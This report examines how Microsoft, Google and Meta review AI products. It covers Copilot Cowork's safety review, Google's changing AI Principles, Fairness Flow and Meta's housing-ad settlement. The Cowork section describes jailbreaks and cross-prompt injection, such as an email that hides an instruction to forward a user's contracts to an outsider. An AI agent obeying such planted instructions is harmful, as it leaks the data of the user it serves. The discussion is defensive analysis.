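Microsoft put Copilot Cowork through a Sensitive Uses review before releasing it in 2026. Cowork is an AI agent that does office work inside Microsoft 365, the company's suite of email, calendar and document software. A user describes a job in ordinary language, and Cowork carries it out, for example by arranging a meeting or sending an email with attachments.

Microsoft attributes the review to Cowork's "agentic capabilities", but none of the three conditions mentions agents, and Microsoft does not specify which one Cowork met. The effect on people's jobs is a likely candidate. A manager could ask an agent with access to years of emails to pick out the weakest member of a team, and Microsoft has built Cowork to refuse requests to evaluate individual employees or profile people by protected characteristics. Alternatively, Microsoft may simply prefer to review powerful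 agents while it is still learning how they fail.

The Sensitive Uses team and the AI Red Team identified several main risks. Cowork might produce harmful content, or do its work inaccurately or unreliably. A user might "jailbreak" it, or persuade it to ignore its safety rules. An attacker might also use cross-prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that the agent will read. For instance, an email from a stranger could include an instruction to forward the user's contracts to an outside address. Injection is much more serious in an agent that can send information than in a chatbot that only summarises text.

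The product team designed its own tests for these risks, checking whether Cowork avoided harmful output, resisted jailbreaks and injections, kept to its task, and based its work on relevant material. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" with no loss of performance. It does not give the number of attacks, the share that succeeded, or the baseline for the comparison, which could be an early version of Cowork or a different product.

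Microsoft has published figures for other products. In the company's tests, its Phi-4 models inferred sensitive attributes, such as a speaker's personality or country of origin, from 27% of the voice prompts designed to test for this. Instructing the models not to do this cut the rate to 0.4%. For Copilot Studio, a tool for building chatbots, Microsoft reported that the pass rate on relevant questions rose from 88.6% to 95.7% after it improved safeguards against unsupported answers. Customers could use similar figures for Cowork to judge how far to trust it with their email, and attackers would learn very little from a success rate alone.

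The main safeguard is the user's approval. Cowork must ask before any action that sends or changes content, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. This exception spares someone who has asked Cowork to email a summary to the team from confirming it again, but it also removes a chance to catch mistakes. If hidden text in a source document had distorted the summary, the email could go out before anyone had read it.

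Cowork also treats outside material with caution and warns the user about suspected injections. It can only reach files the user can already open, which limits the damage an attack could do, though less so for someone with access to sensitive files, such as a finance director. Its output carries a label showing that AI helped produce it.

Microsoft released Cowork to early-access customers in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. The company says this gave it time to collect feedback and check that the safeguards worked in real use. It does not report what it learned in those three months, or whether the Sensitive Uses team had to approve the general release.

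### Who can approve, impose conditions or refuse

Microsoft's documents are clearer about who gives advice than about who has the final word.

| Power | Who has it | What Microsoft leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Reviewers chosen through each division's compliance process approve the impact assessment | Who signs the final release decision, and whether the experts must agree to it |
| Impose conditions | Expert reviewers, for generative AI; the Sensitive Uses team, for sensitive uses | How often they do so, and what happens if a team misses a condition |
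| Escalate | Teams must take unresolved problems to the Office of Responsible AI | Who now settles a dispute between the office and the head of a product group |
| Refuse | Company policy rules out some restricted uses; in an older procedure, senior leaders decided the hardest cases | Whether the office can stop a launch on its own authority |

Microsoft's firmest prohibitions concern restricted uses, which it limits by policy in advance. In 2022, teams only had to follow the requirements for each restricted use, which did not necessarily include a ban. Microsoft later added restricted uses to match the European Union's bans on practices such as social scoring. Under the 2026 Deployer Chapter, a deployment in a restricted category "cannot proceed". Such a rule doesn't depend on anyone's courage, because the reviewer only has to point to it, but it can cover only dangers that Microsoft has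 already identified.

For everything else, the office's strongest written power is in a clause of the 2022 Standard. The clause covers sensitive uses that need higher quality than a system's normal uses. If such a use fails its release criteria, the office reviews the results and will "decide how to proceed", which on a plain reading includes deciding not to proceed. But the clause is narrow, and most of the other requirements only oblige teams to consult the office.

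The older procedure on Microsoft's training page had a clearer chain of command. A champion and the office investigated each case, looked for precedents, and took difficult cases to a working group of the Aether committee. From there a case could go to the full committee, which advised the Senior Leadership Team, and those executives decided "novel, high-impact cases". In its newer accounts, Microsoft describes the panel of experts in place of the working group but doesn't explain whether the executives still decide.

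The page also describes a police agency that wanted facial recognition to identify drivers at traffic stops, check people into prison, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. (This may be the Californian request that Microsoft turned down in 2018.) The working group considered each use separately. It declined the traffic stops but allowed a trial system for the two prison uses, provided that people kept control of it and the agency trained its staff and came back to Microsoft before using it for anything else. Prisons are controlled settings with a known population, so misidentification is less likely there than at the roadside.

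### What the numbers show

The number of reviews has grown quickly. Product teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024 and nearly 2,500 in the year from July 2025 to June 2026, or about ten every working day. The Sensitive Uses team received 300 submissions in 2023 and over 450 in the year to June 2026, bringing the total since 2019 to more than 1,900.

More than 30% of the Sensitive Uses cases in the latest year involved agents or other AI that acts with some independence. A summary page in the same report applies the 30% to the 2,500 generative AI releases instead. Both could be true, but the more detailed passages refer to Sensitive Uses. About a fifth of the systems built for particular customers were for healthcare and the life sciences.

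Microsoft publishes these totals without the number of products its reviewers refused, delayed or changed. On the training page, the company says it has at times advised teams "to not proceed with certain projects", but it gives no number or dates.

The totals measure how busy the reviewers are, but without the outcomes we can infer little about their influence. The total would still be 450 if every sensitive case had gone ahead as the product team first planned. The number of cases can rise because Microsoft is building more AI, it has broadened its definitions, or employees have become better at reporting. It could also rise while the reviews get weaker, if the same number of experts have to spend less time on each case. Microsoft does not report how many people carry out the reviews or how long they take.

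A count of refusals would help, but a low number could mean either that reviewers are afraid to say no or that teams know the rules and drop their worst ideas before anyone has to refuse them, which is what an early impact assessment is meant to achieve. Better figures would show how many products launched unchanged, launched with new conditions, were late, or never launched, and how often an executive overruled the reviewers.

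The case studies are better evidence, because some describe a change to a product. During the Sensitive Uses review of the voice feature in Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, the product team added a mechanism that blocks speech if it differs too much from the available voices, so that the chatbot can't imitate a real person. Before releasing its image generator MAI-Image-1, Microsoft made a filter more sensitive to reduce the chance of worrying pictures of children, and accepted that the filter would also block some harmless pictures. The second change is stronger evidence because it made the product slightly worse for ordinary users.

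These examples show that safety work before release can change what Microsoft ships, but not how often it does, because the company chose which cases to publish and product teams might have made some of the same changes without a review. Microsoft could probably say more, since it has had an internal dashboard since September 2024 that tracks whether teams across the company have completed their responsible-AI requirements.

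## How Google checks projects against its AI Principles

Google's reviewers had to interpret a short public list of principles project by project, while Microsoft's work from a detailed internal rulebook. RESIN led this work at Google until the company split the team in 2024. A year later, Google deleted the list of things it had promised not to build, so its current reviewers apply a different version of the principles.

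### The 2018 principles

The original AI Principles began with seven objectives. Google's AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available only for uses that fit these principles. Below them was a list of four kinds of application that Google would not "design or deploy", which Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reprints in full:

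- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help someone do so
- surveillance technologies that violate "internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

The item on overall harm still allowed Google to proceed with a project that carried a serious risk of harm if the company believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The weapons clause was also fairly narrow. It clearly covered a missile's guidance system and not an army's payroll software, but a lot of military software falls somewhere in between.

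For these cases, reviewers were to consider several factors under the principles, namely how close a technology was to a harmful use, how widely people would use it, whether it was already available elsewhere, and whether Google was supplying a general-purpose tool or building something specially for the customer. When Sundar Pichai announced the principles, he did not specify how Google would be accountable for following them, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. He said Google would keep working with the military on matters such as search and rescue and veterans' health care.

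### From request to decision

A review usually began when a team asked for one. In an early post, Google encouraged employees "at any level" to apply. Teams could also bring questions to experts during office hours, before they had planned a product. *The AI Principles Review Process*, a one-page summary by Google, says reviewers also looked through a stream of new research papers and product ideas, so they did not rely only on requests.

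The reviewers decided which principles applied and then estimated the scale of the possible benefits and harms. They treated earlier decisions as precedents and consulted colleagues who specialised in fields such as privacy, security and fairness. They sometimes consulted outsiders too. For Dynamic World, a dataset that maps land use from satellite images, they worked with the World Resources Institute and with BSR, an organisation specialising in business and human rights.

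In 2022 RESIN defined risk as the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency, so a small fault can be a large risk if it happens often. A translation error that turns "she" into "he" does little damage once, but a popular translation service could repeat it many thousands of times a day. Reviewers also had to consider the harm of *not* launching, for example when a tool could help doctors diagnose a disease. This is reasonable for medical software, but it gives almost any product team an argument for launching.

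According to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* (2022), a review could end in approval, approval with conditions or recommendations, or refusal. Most reviews that year ended in approval, provided that the team followed the reviewers' suggestions. Two recurring conditions were testing the product for fairness with people from varied backgrounds and publishing a data card or model card, a short document that explains where a dataset came from or how well a model performs.

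### The senior council

The hardest cases went to the Advanced Technology Review Council, which Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) describes as a rotating committee of senior product, research and business executives. RESIN and several specialised committees were below the council, and the privacy and safety experts in each product team were below them. 9to5Google reported that Google did not name the council's members when it announced the structure.

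The council ruled on disputes and on cases likely to set a precedent. It also made policy for several product areas and had the final say on new applications that might affect more than one of them. In 2018 it upheld a proposal from Google's cloud business not to sell general-purpose facial recognition. It later approved a tightly restricted tool that recognises celebrities. In 2021 it considered large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, and ruled that research could continue "cautiously" but that Google should not launch one without a full review.

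The executives who held these powers had enough authority to enforce a refusal. But they also had their own products to launch, and Google's description of the council mentions no ethicists or outside members. In this respect the council resembled Microsoft's Responsible AI Council, but Google's council decided individual cases.

Google's cloud business had two committees of its own, one for products and one for custom deals with customers. Four senior executives sat on the deal committee, and a case went higher unless all four agreed. In 2019 the product committee considered software for judging people's creditworthiness and concluded that, with the data and technology of the time, it could disadvantage women and racial minorities. It reached the same conclusion again in mid-2020. The deal committee then turned down many of the custom credit projects it reviewed. In the clearest refusal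 in Google's reports, the cloud business eventually stopped developing such projects altogether until it could reduce the risk.

### Was a review compulsory, and did it bind anyone?

For most of RESIN's existence, reviews were optional for most projects. In 2021 Google wrote that employees were "encouraged" to take part in reviews, and in 2022 that a team "can request" one before launch. The main exception was the council's rule on large language models. By 2023 Google was reporting that it reviewed all its generative AI projects.

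One weakness of a voluntary system is that the teams most likely to apply already care about the problem. A team with a doubtful product and a close deadline had good reason not to apply, unless a colleague or reviewer noticed the project.

The evidence on whether review results were binding is mixed. In Google's one-page summary, reviewers "decide whether to pursue or not pursue" an application. WIRED's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (2024) reports that RESIN sometimes blocked ideas that it thought breached the principles. But in 2022 Google described what reviewers provide as "launch guidance", which sounds more like advice. None of these accounts explains what would happen if a team launched after a refusal, or whether RESIN's managers could change a reviewer's conclusion. The second question became important in 2023, when Google was preparing to launch its chatbot Bard.

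### Two reviews from start to finish

Google's 2022 update describes one project from request to outcome. Researchers on the Google Translate team had built a dataset for measuring gender mistakes in translation. Spanish sentences often leave out the subject, so a program that translates them into English one at a time has no reliable way to choose between "he" and "she". The researchers wanted to test a new model that used the surrounding sentences as well. They used Wikipedia biographies because these contain many pronouns and the person's gender is known.

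The team requested an AI Principles review and fairness testing. Reviewers examined the choice of Wikipedia as a source, the balance between men and women, and the small number of biographies of non-binary people. They also checked how the team had covered non-Western names by choosing people from 90 countries. They then recommended that the team publish a data card. The team released the dataset publicly, with a warning that it addressed only one specific problem in translation.

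Google reports that the new models made 67% fewer gender errors than the older ones. The researchers achieved this, and they might well have done so without a review. The only change Google clearly attributes to the reviewers is the data card, which is a modest result but useful to anyone who reuses the dataset. This was also an easy case, since the project's whole purpose was to reduce bias.

Imagen and Parti, two programs that generate pictures from a written description, were a harder case. Reviewers saw that realistic pictures of people could lead to deepfakes, pornography and demeaning stereotypes, so Google at first blocked the programs from drawing people at all, even in internal trials. Employees who tried them were disappointed, especially because other companies' programs had no such limit. Researchers later generated 20,000 artificial faces and found that an existing filter could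 reliably pick out the photorealistic ones. Google then allowed people in the pictures as long as no face looked like a photograph.

The filter did not solve the problem of stereotypes. Early tests showed that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender roles, and Google decided not to release it to the public that year. WIRED also credits RESIN with stopping the release of image generators. The review worked as it should, because the reviewers' concerns led to a restriction, the restriction led to an experiment, and the evidence justified a looser restriction. But in 2023 Google weighed the risk of deepfakes against the benefits to small businesses and creators, and agreed to make the technology available with strict testing and filters.

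### More than 500 reviews

Google "more than doubled" its AI Principles reviews in 2023, to over 500, or about two every working day for a team of roughly 30 people with other duties. Most of the reviews concerned plans to put generative AI models into products and services. To cope, Google began checking early product designs through a company-wide process before launch, and moved more of the work into its ordinary systems for managing business risk.

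The figure of 500 does not show how many projects reviewers refused, delayed or changed. It also counts reviews rather than projects, and one project can have several. LaMDA, the language model Google was testing with the public in 2022, had gone through eleven by the end of that year.

Google's other totals are hard to reconcile with this one. WinBuzzer reported that the company had completed about 100 reviews when it announced its review structure in 2018. If 500 was more than double the previous year's number, Google carried out fewer than 250 reviews in 2022. Yet in mid-2022 it referred to "thousands" of reviews since 2019. The larger figure may include informal consultations, or reviews by the cloud and health committees. The totals are therefore a poor guide to whether scrutiny was increasing.

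### The 2025 revision

On 4 February 2025, Google replaced the seven objectives with three broad headings, "bold innovation", "responsible development and deployment" and "collaborative progress, together", and removed the list of excluded applications. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) found that all four exclusions were still on the company's website on 30 January. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) pointed out that the change came a few weeks after Pichai attended President Donald Trump's inauguration.

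Google gave its reasons in a blog post that Demis Hassabis co-wrote. It said that AI had grown from a research topic into a technology that billions of people use, and that governments and international bodies had since published their own standards. It also cited a global competition for leadership in AI. Google argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

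Human rights groups criticized Google's decision to drop its ban on AI for weapons. In Amnesty International's *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), the researcher Matt Mahmoudi called it a "dangerous precedent". Human Rights Watch, quoted by Data Center Dynamics, contrasted Google's earlier refusal to build AI for weapons with its new wish to support national security, and warned that armies were already relying on faulty and incomplete data. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the reference to human rights in Google's new wording "almost meaningless".

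Hassabis has maintained that "nothing's changed about our principles", according to Transformer. A comparison with the new text, Google's *AI Principles*, does not bear this out:

| Excluded in 2018 | Nearest wording since 2025 | What a reviewer can still argue |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm | Benefits must "substantially outweigh" foreseeable risks | Much the same as before |
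| Weapons | None | The risks are too great, or the use would breach international law |
| Surveillance that violates international norms | None, apart from a general aim to promote privacy and security | The project threatens privacy or human rights |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | "Appropriate" oversight and due diligence to align with those principles, user goals and social responsibility | The oversight or due diligence is inadequate |

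If a defence ministry had asked Google in 2024 for software that picks targets for armed drones, a reviewer could have ended the discussion by citing the weapons clause. Today the reviewer would have to argue that the benefits do not substantially outweigh the risks, and colleagues could reply that Google's own announcement counts national security as a benefit. The reviewer might still win, but the outcome would depend much more on who takes part in the review.

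The change also undercut some of RESIN's work on surveillance. In 2022 the team was testing a framework for applying that clause. Reviewers first considered what kind of surveillance a project involved, then who would use it, and then what safeguards could limit the harm, such as a contract requiring the customer to blur faces. With BSR's help, Google had concluded that any acceptable use must at least be legitimate, legal, necessary and proportionate. These criteria come from human rights law, so reviewers can still apply them, but the promise that the framework was designed to enforce is gone.

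The critics may have overestimated how much the old list prevented. While it was in force, Google was supplying AI tools to Israel's military and leading arms manufacturers under a contract called Project Nimbus (Sam Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). A general-purpose cloud service could pass a test based on a technology's "principal purpose", whoever the customer was. Google mainly gave up the ability to refuse the clearest cases, such as a purpose-built weapon, without an argument. That still mattered, because the pressure to say yes can be strongest in those cases.

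### The current procedure

Google now checks AI mainly through its launch process. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) divides the rules into requirements for models and for the applications built on them. Model developers must filter the training data, test the model against the company's safety, privacy and security criteria, and document how they trained it. The rules for an application depend on what it does and who will use it. Executives with expertise in responsible AI then review the test results, safeguards and remaining risks "before making a launch decision".

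For example, an app that lets teenagers make short videos would use a model that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum had already approved. The app's developers would have to add a reliable marker, such as Google's SynthID watermark, to show that AI made the videos, and might need to provide parental controls. Central risk experts and one of the application forums would then examine the app. After launch, Google would monitor feedback and signs of misuse.

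Google also tests its systems by attacking them. It says its Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. For Gemini 3, a model released that year, the company also brought in outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute. Google handles the most dangerous capabilities under a separate procedure, the Frontier Safety Framework.

RESIN's job is now split between executives, who make the launch decisions, and DeepMind and the central experts, who share the reviewing. The Trust and Safety department appears to have the leading role outside DeepMind, since its vice president, Laurie Richardson, introduced both the 2025 and the 2026 reports. Google's 2026 description of its governance forums omits the Advanced Technology Review Council. It includes the AGI Futures Council, which is not a replacement because it only gives advice.

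The new system is stronger than RESIN's in one way, because a team can decide not to ask for an ethics review but can't easily avoid the launch process. It is also better suited to the number of AI products that Google now releases. But most of the published requirements concern what a product might do wrong, such as giving dangerous advice or producing sexual images of children. RESIN could also ask whether Google should build something at all, even when the project was still a research idea. According to the 2026 report, the AI Principles guide launch reviews, so reviewers may still raise that question, but the principles now give them less basis for doing so.

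Government contracts are the most important test of this, because a contract can be objectionable even if the model works perfectly. In April 2026 Google announced an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon for classified work. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a BBC investigation, reports that the agreement permits any lawful government purpose, and rules out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons only where appropriate human oversight is lacking. Google told the BBC that it reviews all its public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes checking them against the AI Principles. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind that October, thought the company's oversight was inadequate for military work, and told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto how the Pentagon used its AI.

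## What Meta's Responsible AI team did

Meta's Responsible AI team had a broad mandate but worked mainly on bias. Meta, then called Facebook, gave the team the overall goal of "ensuring that AI at Facebook benefits people and society" (Facebook, 2021). The company grouped its responsible-AI efforts under five "pillars", which drew heavily on principles from a European Commission expert group and from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries.

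| Pillar | Work Facebook credited to the team | Other work Facebook listed |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security | None by name | A company-wide privacy review; research on training AI without exposing personal data |
| Fairness and inclusion | Fairness Flow, a tool for measuring bias; a framework for judging how far each product had got with fairness | Casual Conversations, a set of test videos; advice from employees and outside experts |
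| Robustness and safety | None by name | A red team that attacked the company's moderation systems |
| Transparency and control | Standard documents describing AI models, made with product teams | Explanations of why a user sees a post or an ad |
| Accountability and governance | An impact assessment, still in development | Existing launch reviews; appeals against content removal |

The team may have done more than the table suggests, especially on privacy, since it merged with a privacy group in 2020. But its finished work was mostly about fairness. The impact assessment, which could have brought the team closer to product decisions, was still at an early stage three years after the team began.

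### Tools for measuring bias

Fairness Flow compares how well an AI model works for different groups of people. Isabel Kloumann, a research scientist, brought an early version to the team when it started in 2018. Facebook first used the tool on its job recommendations, comparing their quality for men and women and for people over and under 40. The company didn't say whether it had found any bias, according to Quartz's *Facebook says it has a tool to detect bias*.

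An engineer gives Fairness Flow the model's predictions, the correct answers and the group each example belongs to. The tool then calculates the model's performance for each group and shows how statistically confident the engineer can be in the results, according to Facebook's *How we’re using Fairness Flow to help build AI that works better* (2021). Suppose a spam filter wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate posts overall. If Urdu speakers write a fifth of the legitimate posts, that average could hide an error rate of 6% for them and 1% for everyone else.

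The "correct" answers may also be biased, because people usually supply them. Fairness Flow can check for this by comparing ordinary reviewers' decisions with experts'. It uses signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that separates how hard a judgement is from how readily someone says yes.

For example, reviewers might catch 84% of the bullying in men's posts and wrongly flag 16% of the harmless ones. For women's posts, they might catch 93% of the bullying and wrongly flag 31% of the harmless posts. In the standard version of the theory, the women's posts are then no harder to judge, but reviewers are quicker to call them bullying. If the women's posts were harder to judge, reviewers would tend to miss more bullying and flag more harmless posts.

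Engineers using Fairness Flow still had to choose among its four definitions of fairness, which can conflict. For example, a speech recognition program that is 96% accurate for one accent and 90% accurate for another meets a requirement of at least 85% accuracy for everyone, but fails a test of equal accuracy. Facebook's guidelines suggested which definition to use in each situation, but Hao reported that nobody enforced the guidelines.

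In March 2021 the tool was still optional. Facebook said it wanted to require comprehensive fairness assessments eventually, but first needed methods that suited more of its products. Engineers had little incentive to run an extra test, because their pay still depended partly on engagement and growth. When Zuckerberg made bias a priority in 2018, Facebook had measured it in almost none of the thousands of models it was running. In an account of its fairness work, the company later credited the team with helping to make "an initial set" of its AI systems fairer.

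The Next Web's *Facebook’s feckless Fairness Flow won’t fix its broken AI* dismissed the tool as an opt-in way to "observe and report". Facebook partly agreed, calling it a diagnostic tool that could not resolve fairness problems on its own. Diagnosis is still useful, because teams have to measure a disparity before they can fix it. VentureBeat's *AI experts warn Facebook’s anti-bias tool is completely insufficient* reported, for example, that an Instagram system disabled the accounts of Black users in the United States 50% more often than those of white users. But a product team that found such a disparity with Fairness Flow could decide for itself what to do about it.

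Casual Conversations, a dataset for researchers outside the company as well, contains over 45,000 videos of people of different ages, genders and apparent skin tones, filmed in different lighting. Researchers can run a face detector on the videos to see, for example, whether it fails more often on darker skin and whether this happens only in dim light. Facebook presented the dataset as part of its fairness work but did not say that the Responsible AI team had made it.

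### Misinformation and the ranking of posts

In an investigation published in March 2021, Hao argued that the team was neglecting the harm Facebook was best known for. Facebook's ranking models predict which posts a person will like, share or comment on, and put those posts higher in the feed. Product teams tested each new model on a small share of users and discarded it if engagement fell too much.

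Facebook had known for years that this rewarded harmful material. According to an internal presentation from 2016, 64% of joins to extremist groups came from the company's recommendation tools. In November 2018 Zuckerberg published a chart showing that posts got more engagement the closer they came to breaking Facebook's rules. His answer was to train other models to find such posts and push them down the feed, but the ranking models kept promoting the ones those models missed.

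The Responsible AI team never had the job of changing the ranking models. In its early days, before Zuckerberg turned the team towards bias, someone proposed hiding comments with extreme views unless a user chose to see them. According to Hao, no other team had a mandate to change the ranking models to limit misinformation either. She checked this against a list that company spokespeople gave her of its other projects on misinformation, hate speech and polarisation.

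Facebook replied that it spread this work across several teams, and Quiñonero, who led the Responsible AI team, said it was "not feasible" for his staff to study everything. Neither reply contradicts Hao's claim about what the team worked on. Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, had told her that a company should create a dedicated team when a problem is important and poorly defined, which is an argument against spreading the work.

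Hao's explanation is harder to confirm. She says that work on bias could head off regulation, while work on misinformation threatened growth. Former employees told her that managers resisted projects that reduced engagement, but many of her sources were anonymous, and Facebook disputes her account of its motives. Even if the company worked on bias for good reasons, it could have left ranking alone for bad ones.

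A fairness test would not have exposed the problem with ranking. A model could be equally accurate for every group at predicting which false stories people would share, and Fairness Flow would not flag it. Ellery Roberts Biddle, of the research group Ranking Digital Rights, made a similar point to Hao, asking whether recommending extremist groups to everyone would count as fair.

Two weeks after the article appeared, Representative Debbie Dingell cited it at a congressional hearing and asked Zuckerberg whether the claim in his 2018 chart was still accurate (Ohlheiser, 2021, *Mark Zuckerberg still won't address the root cause of Facebook's misinformation problem*). That June, Facebook's account of its five pillars mentioned that users could turn off personalised ranking. This helps people who know about the setting and use it, but it doesn't change what everyone else sees.

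### Building tools and reviewing launches

The Responsible AI team appears to have had no formal part in release decisions. Facebook hoped the team's impact assessment would "complement our existing launch review processes", which suggests other people ran those reviews. Fairness was one of the standards in the company's privacy review, so a reviewer there could have raised it. A separate Responsible Innovation team advised product groups on possible harms. But product teams decided how to measure fairness in their own systems.

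Facebook's policy department, under Joel Kaplan, had more power to stop a model than the Responsible AI team did. A former researcher told Hao that Kaplan's staff checked whether misinformation detectors affected conservatives more than liberals, and blocked those that did. One was a model for spotting false medical claims, which had clearly cut the number of people who saw anti-vaccine campaigns.

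The Responsible AI team's own guidance, written later, contradicted this. Suppose 6% of one political group's posts contain medical falsehoods, and 3% of the other's do. An accurate detector would flag twice as large a share of the first group's posts, which would be fair under the team's guidance. To affect both groups equally, the detector would have to ignore falsehoods from the first group or flag truthful posts from the second.

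A spokesperson for Kaplan's department denied that it routinely blocked such work and said the press had mischaracterised individual cases. He would not comment on the record about the retraining of misinformation models, so the account of the medical detector relies on one unnamed researcher, though newspapers had reported similar interventions by the department.

A team that builds tools can cover far more models than reviewers can. Fairness Flow could measure a model repeatedly after launch, while Google's RESIN had to examine projects one at a time. But RESIN could look at a whole product and sometimes hold it back, whereas Facebook's team had to persuade engineers to fix the problems it showed them.

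### The housing lawsuit

Facebook's advertising system was biased, and the company changed how it delivered housing ads only after a lawsuit. An advertiser chooses an eligible audience, such as adults in a certain city, but Facebook's algorithms decide which of those people see the ad. If the algorithms predict that men are more likely to click, they may show the ad mostly to men, even if the advertiser wanted to reach everyone.

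The US housing department investigated Facebook and charged it with discrimination. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta and announced a settlement on the same day. *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* describes the case as the department's first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum but a trivial sum for the company.

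The settlement's more demanding terms required Meta to stop letting housing advertisers use a tool that found people similar to their existing contacts, and to build a system that reduced differences by race and sex in who saw housing ads. If the government found the new system inadequate, the settlement would end and the case would go to court. Meta launched the system, called the Variance Reduction System, for US housing ads in January 2023.

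The Responsible AI team's part in this system is uncertain. A "Policy Manager, Responsible AI" signed the explanation Meta (2023) published at launch, so someone with a responsible-AI role was involved at least in presenting it. The technical paper, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), lists twelve Meta authors but not their teams.

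### How the Variance Reduction System works

The system compares two distributions of impressions, where an impression is one showing of an ad. The eligible ratio is a group's share of all the ads, from any advertiser, that the eligible audience saw in the past 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions of the ad in question. Meta calls the gap between them the "variance", which here has a different meaning from the usual one in statistics:

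variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose a landlord's ad has had 2,000 impressions:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible ratio | 55% | 45% |
| Impressions of this ad | 600 | 1,400 |
| Delivery ratio | 30% | 70% |
| Difference | 25 points | 25 points |

The variance is half the sum of 25 and 25, or 25%. This is the share of impressions that would have to move from men to women for the two distributions to match, or 500 of the 2,000. Halving the sum avoids counting each moved impression twice, once as a loss for men and once as a gain for women. To bring the variance down to 10%, the main threshold in the settlement, Meta would have to move 300 impressions.

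The system changes who sees an ad's future impressions because Meta can't take back the earlier ones. Meta holds an automatic auction for each ad space, and an ad's score is the advertiser's bid plus a figure for quality. The system multiplies the bid part of the score to make a housing ad more or less likely to win. If the landlord's ad has a bid of 2.00 and a quality figure of 1.00, it scores 3.00 and loses to a rival that scores 3.60. A multiplier of 1.4 raises its score to 3.80, and it wins.

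The part of the system that adjusts bids does not receive the viewer's sex or race. It receives a numerical summary of the viewer's behaviour and a signal showing which groups have seen too little of the ad. It has learned from past data when a higher bid is likely to reduce the gap, so in effect it relies on behaviour that tends to differ between groups. One controller handles sex and another handles race, and if their outputs conflict, the system doesn't raise the bid.

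Meta uses the sex that users report, but it has to estimate race from surnames and postal codes, using census statistics. These estimates can be wrong about individuals, but the system only needs totals for each ad. Meta adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can work out an individual's race from them.

In a two-week test on Meta's platforms, the better version of the system cut the share of housing ads with a variance above 10% by 76% for sex and 54% for race. In simulations, the cuts were larger, at 92% and 68%. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the difference to the demands of running the system live and to simulations that imperfectly reproduced real auctions.

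### Results and loopholes

The settlement set numerical fairness targets for Meta. By the end of 2023, among housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, the variance had to be no more than 10% for sex in 91.7% of ads and no more than 10% for race in 81.0%, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. The agreement also provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026 and regular checks by a consultancy, Guidehouse. Writing for Meta in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023) noted that Guidehouse's first two reports found that the company had met the agreed standards.

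Guidehouse's checks were limited, however. Meta proposed and paid the firm, with the Justice Department's consent, and Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied. For *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues instead bought ads and tracked their delivery. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads, each with a budget of $20 for a day, and labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on.

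By the settlement's measure, the system worked. In all 18 comparisons that looked at race, it reduced the variance from above 10% to below 10%, and in 15 of them to below 5%. Meta doesn't disclose the eligible ratio, so the researchers estimated it from the average result of the ads with the system on. This estimate probably makes the system look somewhat better than it is, but the change in who saw the ads was clear.

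With the system on, though, the same budget reached about 10% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons using a hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it, including the group the system was supposed to help. The researchers then tried splitting the advertiser's budget, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's method. The extra cost therefore came from Meta's design and was not necessary for fairness.

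The settlement also left loopholes. Variance is based on impressions rather than people, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman has zero variance if its eligible audience is evenly split. The targets also count a small ad the same as one with a million impressions. Using a sample of political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that exempting the largest 19% of ads, as the target for race would allow, could leave 79% of impressions outside the target. They did not show that Meta had done this.

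The system also ignores discrimination based on disability or national origin, as well as bias against people with a particular combination of characteristics, such as Black women. Ebadolahi (2025) points out these gaps in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide based on the same research.

### What the legal order added

Even with these faults, the settlement led Meta to change its housing ad auctions, which Facebook's internal mandate had not done. Facebook had been able to compare models across groups since 2018, but in March 2021 it was only "starting to use" Fairness Flow to look for errors in its advertising system. The settlement gave Meta a deadline and a numerical target, and the company could face a trial if it failed to meet them. Meta made the change throughout the United States within about six months, although it had been working with the government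 on the problem for longer.

Neither the court nor the Justice Department could have designed the new system without Meta employees who understood its auctions. Staff who had spent years working on fairness may have made the system easier to build, but they would have had much less influence without an order that product managers had to obey.

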